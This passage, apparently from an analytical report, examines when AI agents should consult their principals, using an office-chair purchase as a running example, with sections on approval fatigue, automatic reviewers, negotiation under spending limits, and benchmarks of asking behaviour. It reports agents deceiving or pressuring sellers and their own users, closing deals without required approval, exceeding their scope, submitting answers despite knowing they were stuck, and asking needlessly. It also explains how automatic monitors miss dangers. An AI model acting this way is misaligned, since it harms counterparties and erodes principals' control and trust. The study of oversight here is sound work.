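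However, whether it is better to review only ten requests depends on the ranking. If the ten include the bad action less than 29% of the time, reviewing everything is better, even when the bad action comes late. Ten requests picked at random would include it 10% of the time, and she would catch it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Neither policy protects her much. Suppose the bad action is a wrong chair order with a 300-euro restocking fee, and a quick look at a request costs her 1 euro. Reviewing everything costs 100 euros and saves 15 on average. Reviewing ten costs 10 euros and saves about 36, but leaves her with an average loss of 264 from the fee.

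This model leaves out several things that matter:

- She may refuse harmless actions, which delays the work.
- Bad actions aren't equally bad. A ranking that puts irreversible actions first could miss more mistakes and still prevent more harm.
- About 7% of the requests on the short list are bad, instead of 1%, so she might catch more than 17% of them.
- The program that ranks the actions may overlook the same things she does.

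The rates were measured for computer commands, and nobody has measured them for purchases. She would probably recognise a wrong chair more easily than a dangerous shell command.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A model scored each action for risk, and a program sent every action above a cutoff to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests was

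r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 perfectly, then gets two percentage points worse with each request until only 20% of the judgments are reliable.

With this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the program sent everything for review, and 42% got through when it sent 64%. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72%. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people. Real reviewers also don't start out perfect, as Anthropic's 17% figure shows.

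None of these studies establishes how many requests a person can safely handle. Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer who has answered 50 prompts in a session is well past that limit, at least for routine commands.

### Supervising an agent with fewer prompts

The principal can approve a plan instead of each step. The office manager might approve "compare three sellers, then order 40 of model A for at most 7,600 euros with free returns", which replaces perhaps twenty prompts with one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But an approved plan protects her only if the agent follows it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for. As with any approval, a program should therefore check the final order against what she approved.

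Sorting actions into risk tiers saves attention for the actions that could do damage. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later. Other actions, such as running commands and contacting websites, go to an automatic reviewer.

People won't agree on which actions belong in which tier. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles. It rated 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Real people might differ less or more, but a company can't expect one set of tiers to suit every principal.

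An automatic reviewer can read every action without tiring. Anthropic explains that the one in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders those. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

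In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An automatic reviewer could easily make the same mistake about an office manager who writes "get the chairs sorted this week" but hasn't agreed to a final sale.

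An automatic reviewer that filters requests could also make the remaining ones easier for a person to judge. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are bad, and the reviewer performs like the earlier version of auto mode. It would flag 83 bad actions and about 40 harmless ones. The office manager would then see about 123 requests, two thirds of them bad, so she would have good reason to read each one. If only ten of the 10,000 actions were bad, about one in six flagged requests would be bad, compared with one in a thousand without the filter.

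Running an agent in a restricted environment limits the damage it can do, without anyone having to approve its actions. A coding agent, for example, can run in a sandbox, a part of the computer from which it can't reach other files or the internet. But according to Anthropic, every new capability has to be configured, and any task that needs the internet breaks this isolation. An agent that buys chairs has to deal with the outside world, but the office manager could give it a shop account that lets it fill a basket but not pay.

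Checking afterwards doesn't interrupt the work, and the principal can do it when she has time. But it can't undo a final sale, and it requires a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking the reviewers, for instance by tracking whether they spend less time per request while approving just as many. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge employees' performance.

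Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having approvers state their reasons before approving, an idea they take from earlier research and list among many other measures. At high-stakes moments, the agent would ask a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An office manager who has to write "I can return these chairs" may check whether she can. This also addresses the failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people checked but didn't ask what their checks could show.

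The drawback of asking people to explain each approval is the time it takes. If each explanation takes 30 seconds, a hundred requests take 50 minutes and ten take five. Someone who has to explain a hundred approvals would probably start pasting in the same sentence, so requiring explanations suits cases where other measures have already reduced the requests to a few important decisions.

These measures work better together than separately. A sandbox or a limited account contains the harm, an automatic reviewer handles the routine actions, and the principal decides on the plan and on the few commitments she can't undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

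### Designing the question and the check together

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use, and that the systems help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much. Asking for approval doesn't achieve this by itself, because a request protects the principal only if she checks it.

*The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati, makes this point mathematically. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts it or checks. The person's judgment can change the outcome only if the agent asks and she checks. If it asks and she trusts it, the agent does what it would have done anyway.

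Take the chair order with the restocking fee, where the agent is 80% sure of model A. Suppose that being asked costs the office manager 5 euros and checking costs another 5, and that she always notices a wrong order when she checks. The table gives her average loss in euros:

| | She trusts the agent | She checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 60 | 65 |
| The agent asks | 65 | 10 |

The principal loses least when the agent asks and she checks. But if she has stopped checking, each question costs her 5 euros and prevents no losses, so an agent that learns from results will stop asking. If the agent never asks, she gains nothing by being ready to check requests. Neither can reduce her losses from 60 euros to 10 by changing alone, so the designer has to change both behaviors at once.

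The escalation threshold also depends on how well she checks. Suppose she catches only a share k of the wrong orders and never refuses a right one. Asking for confirmation is then worthwhile when

p < 1 − c/(kw).

With the restocking fee and a cost of 10 euros per request, the confidence threshold for ordering without asking falls from 96.7% to 80.4% if she catches 17% of the wrong orders, and to 33.3% if she catches 5%. At 80% confidence, a request to a fresh reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers saves barely more than it costs, and a request to a tired one loses money. A quick click costs less than 10 euros, which raises the threshold, but a designer still can't set it without knowing how often the principal catches mistakes.

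Overman and Bayati tested whether an agent and a human overseer can learn to coordinate. They built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and marked the risky steps. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human checked at 99.8% and 2.7%. Always asking and never asking both scored worse than this selective asking. But the simulated human never tired and was trained on the same rewards as the agent. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for later work.

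## Consulting the principal in the middle of a negotiation

So far the seller has set the price, and the agent has only had to decide whether to pay it. When the price is negotiable, an agent that must ask the office manager before agreeing may get a better deal than one that can agree on its own.

Suppose the seller would accept 6,000 euros or more for 40 of model A, and the office manager would pay up to 8,000. Both gain from any price in between, and if neither has an advantage they might meet at 7,000. Now suppose she has told the agent to spend at most 6,500, and the seller knows this. The seller should accept 6,500, since the alternative is no sale and 6,500 is still 500 more than its minimum. By giving her agent less authority, she pays 500 euros less than the 7,000 they might otherwise have agreed on.

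### How weakness becomes strength

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). If both sides know the range of prices they would both accept, each knows that the other would rather concede than lose the deal, so there is no natural stopping point within the range. One side can settle the price by visibly giving up its freedom to concede.

Schelling's example is a buyer who wants to pay 16,000 dollars for a house that is worth 20,000 to him. If he says that 16,000 is his maximum, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he is an agent whose board has authorized at most 16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, then the seller has to accept 16,000 or keep the house. The tactic fails if the seller has already committed himself to 19,000 in the same way, because then neither side can change its price and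 there is no sale.

Schelling repeated the argument in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam applied it to negotiators who may agree to anything but need approval at home afterwards. He calls the set of deals that would be approved the win-set. A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it lets the other side press for more concessions. A small one gives the negotiator an excuse to refuse them. During the talks on the Panama Canal, for example, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

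The office manager's win-set is every price she would accept for the chairs, up to 8,000 euros. The seller won't go below 6,000, so lowering her limit to 6,500 gets her a better price, but at 5,900 she gets no chairs.

An AI agent buying for its principal can have a fixed price ceiling, like Schelling's buyer, or need her approval for a deal, like Putnam's diplomats. If it needs approval, the seller has to guess what she would accept. Putnam argues that the negotiator does best if the other side believes the proposed deal is certain to be approved and one slightly worse for the principal isn't. Giving a reason for the limit helps make this believable. Schelling observed that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle or a round number, so "the same price per chair as last year" is easier to defend than 6,430 euros.

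Both argued from examples and did not test the tactic in an experiment. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using it deliberately. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining, contends that he misrepresented what happened in two of his main cases, Cuba and Vietnam.

### When the seller should insist that the agent ask

The seller has another option when it hears about the 6,500 limit. It can reply, "Ask your boss for 7,000." Suppose the wait costs the seller 100 euros, the offer of 6,500 stays open, and r is the chance that the office manager raises the limit to 7,000. Insisting gains the seller 500 euros with probability r, so it is worthwhile when

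500r > 100, or r > 20%.

The limit therefore holds only if the seller thinks she will probably refuse. If there is also a 10% chance that the office manager loses patience and buys elsewhere, the seller risks its 500-euro profit as well, and r must exceed 30%.

Schelling saw this weakness. In another of his examples, a buyer bets a third party 5,000 dollars that he won't pay more than 16,000 for the house. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling argued that such a commitment mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to concede. The seller of the chairs could likewise ask to speak to the office manager directly.

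Diplomats do something similar when they refuse to deal with a counterpart of lower rank. Putnam thinks this is rational and not just protocol, because a country might bargain better through a mere clerk. He adds that opponents may demand that a negotiator get enough latitude at home before talks begin.

### Limits that the seller can see

The seller also has to know that the limit exists. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which both sides send agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts. They proved that an outcome can then become the only equilibrium (the only result from which nobody has a reason to depart) if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Every price from 6,000 to 8,000 euros meets that condition. Contracts that everyone can see are therefore powerful, but the seller can use them too.

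If the seller can't see the limit, the office manager could announce 6,500 and privately tell the agent to go up to 8,000. The seller knows she could do this, so it has little reason to believe the announcement. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that unobservable contracts don't commit anyone if it is common knowledge that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

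Katz thinks these conditions typically fail, and that terms a principal adopts for other reasons can then commit the agent as a side effect. A company that caps every agent at 6,500 euros to prevent fraud might therefore also get better prices.

A limit on the delegate may not help if the seller's view of it is even slightly unclear. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the other side observes. That result is about a particular kind of model, and *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps although nobody can observe it. Whether it helps depends on the type of delegation, whether the parties meet repeatedly and how likely the other side is to find out.

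A limit can be useful even if it isn't completely fixed. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller's agent who can interrupt the bargaining to renegotiate its own contract. The limit would be worthless if renegotiating took no time, but because it does take time, part of the advantage remains. When the players are patient enough, using an agent always brings some gain. The gain is smaller where people can easily find another trading partner, as they can with ordinary office chairs.

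### The price of a firm limit

A limit that nobody can raise will sometimes prevent a good deal. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the seller needs at least 7,000 euros. Without a limit, the two sides would then split the difference between 7,000 and the 8,000 that the chairs are worth to the office manager, and she would pay 7,500. With a firm limit of 6,500, she loses that deal and the 500 euros she would have gained. In the other 75% of cases the limit saves her 500 euros, so on average it leaves her 250 euros better off. If the chance that the seller needs 7,000 rises to 50%, the limit no longer helps.

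She could avoid the lost deals by letting the agent ask her for more when it has to. But then the seller has a reason to claim that it needs 7,000 even when it would accept less.

The need for approval can also make the other side ask for more. If the seller isn't sure that the office manager will approve a deal, the agent's tentative yes is worth less to the seller. Putnam points out that the seller may also exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer. The United States had this problem after Congress failed to ratify part of a trade deal from the Kennedy Round, so the Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future agreements. The office manager could similarly promise the seller a yes or no by noon, without new conditions.

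Pausing to consult also reveals information to the seller. Suppose the seller thinks that 30% of office managers are flexible and would raise the limit half the time if asked, while the rest never would. The chance of a raise is then 15%, and the seller should settle for 6,500. It asks for 7,000 anyway, and the agent replies that it will have to check. If the agents of flexible managers always check and only one in five of the others do, this reply increases the probability that the manager is flexible from 30% to 68%. The chance of a raise is now 34%, so the seller should wait for the answer. If the agent had refused outright, the seller would have known that the manager wasn't flexible.

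If the agent does consult the principal and she says no, the limit becomes more believable. Putnam mentions negotiators who submit a trial agreement at home to prove that it would fail. This takes some of the principal's time, and it backfires if she says yes.

An agent can give away less by agreeing with its principal beforehand on which prices to refuse outright and which to bring to her. It still has to ask her before accepting an offer, since acceptance usually binds her.

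### When the negotiator is software

A convenient approval button weakens the agent's position because it makes insisting on a consultation less expensive for the seller. Unlike Schelling's board of directors, which couldn't meet for months, an office manager can answer her agent from her phone in a minute. If such a short wait costs the seller 5 euros instead of 100, it is worth insisting on a consultation whenever the chance of a raise exceeds 1%.

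The principal can put some of the delay back, for example by answering questions about price only once a day, or by setting a spending limit that nobody can change until Friday. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and time locks on bank vaults, which protect staff by making it useless to threaten them. A time lock on a spending limit would work the same way, but it would also stop her from raising the limit for a seller who really needed more.

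Software could make limits easier to prove. A digital signature can show that the office manager authorized 6,500 euros on Monday, but it can't rule out that she authorized 8,000 on Tuesday. A payment account that holds only 6,500 euros is better evidence, but the office may have another account. Proof also reveals to the seller the most it can charge. If the seller would have settled for 6,250 euros, revealing the limit costs the manager 250 euros, so she should prove a limit only if she would be happy to pay it.

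Sellers' software can also probe for a limit. If the agent answers at once when a price is within its authority but takes 20 minutes when it has to ask its principal, the software can ask "Could you do 7,000?" without making a binding offer, look at the delay, and then try a lower or higher figure. Each answer halves the range, so six questions narrow a 2,000-euro range to about 31 euros. The agent can prevent this by taking the same time to answer every question about price.

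A seller that deals with thousands of copies of the same agent can learn how often "I'll have to ask" leads to a higher offer. If the average customer gives way, one office manager's firmness won't help her much. The company behind the agent could counter this by building a reputation for agents that never exceed a stated limit, although its customers would have to accept the lost deals. Schelling noted that an insurance company can similarly threaten to go to court more credibly than a private citizen, because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents.

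### Experiments with AI negotiators

No experiment with language-model negotiators seems to have tested the tactic directly. A direct test would involve showing the other side a credible limit in some negotiations but not in others, while keeping everything else the same. Several recent studies come close enough to be useful.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a car and the division of 100 dollars. In some runs, one side's agent could consult a simulated user privately and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. In others, the agent received the same user preferences in its instructions and decided alone.

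Sides with a user earned 13.7% more on average than sides without one. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale where only the price was negotiated, and close to zero in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. The average gain was 7.0% when the user talked to the agent only before the bargaining began and then left it to decide. There was no gain (−0.3%) when the user never said anything more useful than "I'll leave it to you".

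Having someone to consult improved the price only when that person contributed something. This fits Putnam's account, in which needing approval strengthens a negotiator only if approval might be refused. But Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to what the user told the agent, and their comparison can't show how much of it, if any, came from the need for consent. The comparison does suggest that an agent should discuss its limits with the principal before the first offer and stay in touch afterwards.

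With a user present, agents misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, and they treated their own user similarly in 14.3% of games. One agent told its user that it would finalize the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behavior didn't correlate with better results. It also occurred when users sent only stock replies, so the users' demands can't have been the only cause.

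In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested whether agents stay within their limits. The agent negotiates refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal. It may accept good offers on its own, must ask the principal about a range of worse ones, and must refuse anything worse still. Asking uses one of its ten turns and has no other penalty. Across 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), the agent made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model.

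A single consultation at the start wouldn't always have been enough. In 30% of the situations the principal tightened the limit partway through, so an agent could reach a deal that met her original instructions but not her current ones.

The models revealed the principal's true limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. To measure the effect of revealing the limit, Liu used a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the possible gain. When Liu added one sentence stating the true limit, the agent captured nothing, because the scripted opponent offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer.

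For the chairs, this means the agent should hide that the office manager would pay up to 8,000 euros, even if it tells the seller that it may spend only 6,500. Liu's opponent also exploits an agent that reveals how much it may accept without consulting its principal. The opponent's script has no rule for yielding to such a limit, so the benchmark couldn't have shown Schelling's tactic working.

Real opponents may be less ruthless. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can work out what the other side wants but don't reliably use it to get better terms. The models' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A stated limit of 6,500 might therefore lower the price just because it is an early number, whether or not the seller believes it. A test of the tactic would have to separate these two effects, for example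 by having some agents open at 6,500 without mentioning a limit.

Other studies treat a limit as something that the agent must not break, or measure the cost of delay:

- *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has agents bargain for themselves, with no principal, and records a critical violation whenever one offers or accepts a price that is worse than its own limit.
- *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) gives buyers' agents five budgets, the lowest at 80% of the wholesale price, so that sometimes no sensible seller would agree.
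- *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with ideal negotiators, who would settle within two rounds whenever a deal benefits both sides. More capable models captured more of the available gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

### True limits and invented ones

If the office manager has told the agent that it can't spend more than 6,500 euros without asking, the agent can honestly tell the seller so, even if she chose the figure purely to get a better price. As Schelling put it, the way to persuade someone that you won't pay more is to "make it true". But the agent would be lying if it added that the office can't afford more, or if it claimed the 6,500 limit when she had already authorized 8,000.

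In an intermediate case, the principal has written "try to stay around 6,500" and the agent presents this to the seller as a fixed limit. Pan and colleagues call this preference hardening and count it as a bargaining strategy, not as misaligned behaviour, which in their classification includes false claims about the state of the negotiation and invented urgency. The distinction is debatable, since the seller would be equally wrong about what the agent may do.

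The main argument for tolerating invented limits is that they are a convention of bargaining. Buyers routinely understate what they would pay, sellers expect it, and a seller who agrees to 6,500 still makes a profit. The rules for human negotiators partly allow this. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others, but its official comment ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement a party would accept.

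That comment doesn't cover authority, and there is a good reason to treat authority differently. Schelling distinguished deceiving someone about facts from "purely tactical" fooling, such as announcing that you are determined not to go higher. A buyer who announces this may change their mind if the tactic fails, and may not know in advance whether they will. But whether the office manager has authorized 8,000 euros is a fact, and her agent knows it.

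Invented limits also hurt principals whose limits are real. Suppose the office manager would raise a true limit 10% of the time, while an agent with an invented one always gives way when the seller insists. The seller should insist when the overall chance of getting 7,000 exceeds 20%. If a share x of stated limits is invented, this happens when

x + 0.1(1 − x) > 0.2,

which means x > 11%. So once more than about one limit in nine is false, sellers should challenge all of them, and honest office managers have to answer needless questions and wait longer for their chairs.

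*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some language models made up alternatives to the deal they were negotiating, and that OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often. An agent that invents another seller might also invent a spending limit, though the study doesn't report whether any did.

On balance, a false claim of limited authority looks like deception, and the agent doesn't need it. It can refuse to discuss its limit, or say that 7,000 is too much, without lying. If the principal wants the advantage of a limit, she can impose a real one. Schelling noted that an enforceable penalty for lying can help an honest negotiator, because it makes true evidence more convincing. Software could make such a penalty practical, since a log of the agent's instructions would show what it was allowed to spend when it told the seller it couldn't go higher.

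## Testing whether agents ask too often or too rarely

A policy about when to consult the office manager is useful only if the agent follows it, and most tests of AI agents don't measure this. They give the agent complete instructions and check the result. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that in such tests, an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked. Several research groups have therefore built tests with deliberately incomplete instructions.

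### Building the test

The designer starts with a task that the agent can do when given full instructions, such as "order 40 of model A in grey, for delivery to the third floor on the 28th". The designer then removes necessary details, such as the model and the floor, and gives the agent a way to ask for them. A second language model usually plays the office manager, who has the missing details and reveals each one only when the agent asks about it.

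Two numbers describe how well the agent asks. Recall is the share of the gaps that it asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. An agent that asks too rarely has low recall, and one that asks needless questions has low precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. In an example from Elfeki and colleagues, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but F1 is only 14.5%. An agent that asked one good question and guessed the other four details would score 33%.

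The office manager might still prefer the agent that asks 50 questions. When each relevant question finds a different gap, F1 weights needless questions and missed gaps equally. If each question costs her 10 euros and each missed gap 300, the first agent costs her 800 euros and the second 1,210. If a missed gap costs only 30 euros, the first agent costs her 530 euros and the second 130.

### What HiL-Bench found

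HiL-Bench, released in April 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, consists of 300 tasks with 1,131 gaps. Half of the tasks are changes to real software and half are questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. Each has three to five gaps, of three types:

- Missing information (42%), such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how quick.
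- Ambiguous requests (36%), such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which could mean several different lists.
- Contradictions (22%), such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

Every gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact answer that the agent couldn't guess or find in the files. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models without a way to ask solved it at most 5% of the time and at least one model came close to 90% when it had all the answers.

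Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. Similarly, a buyer might not learn that model A comes in two seat heights until they open the shop's page. In a check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could see only the request. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

Four models tried each task three times, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

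| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
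| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

With full information, the models solved 64% to 91% of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved at most 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks.

The paper's F1 scores for software are lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall listed beside them. Claude's average precision and recall give an F1 of 31%, but the paper lists 28%. Averaging the F1 scores from each task could explain the difference, though the paper doesn't say it used this method.

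The recall figures seem more reliable than the precision figures. In a copy of the paper hosted on Scale's site, Elfeki and colleagues give best results of 39% and 9%, and each model's recall differs by less than four points from its figure in the table. But GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database tasks is 55% in that copy and 25% in the table.

The success rates also make the models look worse at asking than they are, because missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in 15% of attempts and has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude's success rate on database tasks was 38%. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 17%. But an agent with Claude's recall would do much better on tasks with only one gap.

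### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The two GPT models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 had information that a column didn't exist in the production database but used it anyway. These models asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps, so they could rarely have found every gap even if each question had addressed one.

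Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer. On software tasks it asked only 2.7.

Claude noticed problems more often but didn't always act on them. Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. This figure comes from only 20 failed database attempts, in which Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, it still submitted an answer this way in 8 of 20.

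Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each model family fails in a consistent way, but their results suggest that the type of task also matters a lot. Claude's precision fell from 62% on database tasks to 28% on software tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 25% to 69% in one copy of the paper and hardly changed in the other. The researchers suspect that models fall back on strong habits from ordinary programming instead of asking.

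### Rewarding good questions

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to ask better by training the open model Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

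This reward implies its own threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. If the question finds a gap with probability p, it is worth asking when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 15%.

The model could therefore gain from asking even if five out of six questions were needless. But on new tasks, its precision improved as well as its recall. *HiL-Bench*, a short summary of the work by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more of the tasks. A copy trained only on database tasks improved on software tasks too, so it had learned something more general than which database details tend to be missing.

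The evidence is limited because each test set had only 30 tasks. Every training task also had incomplete instructions, so the model never practised working without consulting the principal when the instructions were complete.

### The same model with different instructions

A model's harness is the software that gives it tools and standing instructions. HiL-Bench used the same research harness for every model, but people mostly use commercial ones, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these. The agents rarely used the built-in tools for asking questions, in some cases because the harness discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started implementing its plan.

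Trinh and colleagues then added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions about when to use it. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 53% of the tasks, up from 7%, and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15% of tasks solved.

Codex responded most to strong wording, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. The same wording had much less effect on Claude Code, which improved more when the researchers removed its permission to work out answers from the existing code. So developers can't assume that instructions that work for one agent will work for another.

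Both instructions need more testing before they are safe to copy into a product. The first instruction's warning, that an agent will fail if it doesn't ask, is true on these tasks. If the office manager had already specified everything, the warning would be false and might cause needless questions. The second instruction would stop an agent from looking up the model in last year's invoices.

Newer models score far higher. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving 27.7% of all tasks. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Scale Labs doesn't name the measure used in the October list, but if it is the same as in June, the best score almost tripled in about four months.

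It's harder to say why. Two hundred of the tasks are public, and Elfeki and colleagues published a reward function for training on them, so some developers may have trained on similar tasks. The October list also omits precision, so these models may be asking better questions or just more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions, but it gives no figures for this behavior.

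### When the missing detail doesn't matter

An agent also has to recognise when it doesn't need an answer, which HiL-Bench hardly tests. In *LHAW*, also from Scale AI, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to delete one or two pieces of information from existing tasks, then ran agents on the results to see whether the deletion mattered. In 121 of the 285 variants they kept, the agents always failed without the information. In 94 the agents sometimes succeeded, and in the other 70 they always succeeded, so they didn't need to ask.

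The models differed widely in how often they asked. The table shows the results for tasks that use software tools and for code repairs, again with three attempts per task.

| Tasks and model | Attempts with a question | Solved without asking | Solved with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
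| Code, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates both rose by 32 percentage points when they could ask a user questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. A language model acting as judge flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included questions for asking too much, compared with 22% of Claude's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. But on code repairs, GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate by 22 points, while Claude rarely asked and gained nothing.

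Pu and colleagues also tested how an agent responds to a description of its user. With no description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 attempts at the tool tasks. It asked 266 when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure.

Compared with having no user, the agent's average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points with the executive, 23.3 with no description and 25.6 with the waiting user. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. This suggests Claude dropped many of its less useful questions first. A sentence about how busy the office manager is may be an easy way to adjust how often an agent asks, at least with this model.

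How the designer removes a detail can also change the result. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with vague words, such as "the file", could be harder for an agent than deleting it, because the agent confidently guessed what the words meant. "Order the usual chairs" may therefore be a harder test than "order chairs".

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* tests for both errors with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. In a pair about buying chairs, for instance, the shop's page and the seller's email might agree about the return terms in the first task and contradict each other in the second. The agent should order in the first task and hold off in the second. It scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores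 at most 25% on average.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Gemini scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on holding back. Claude scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

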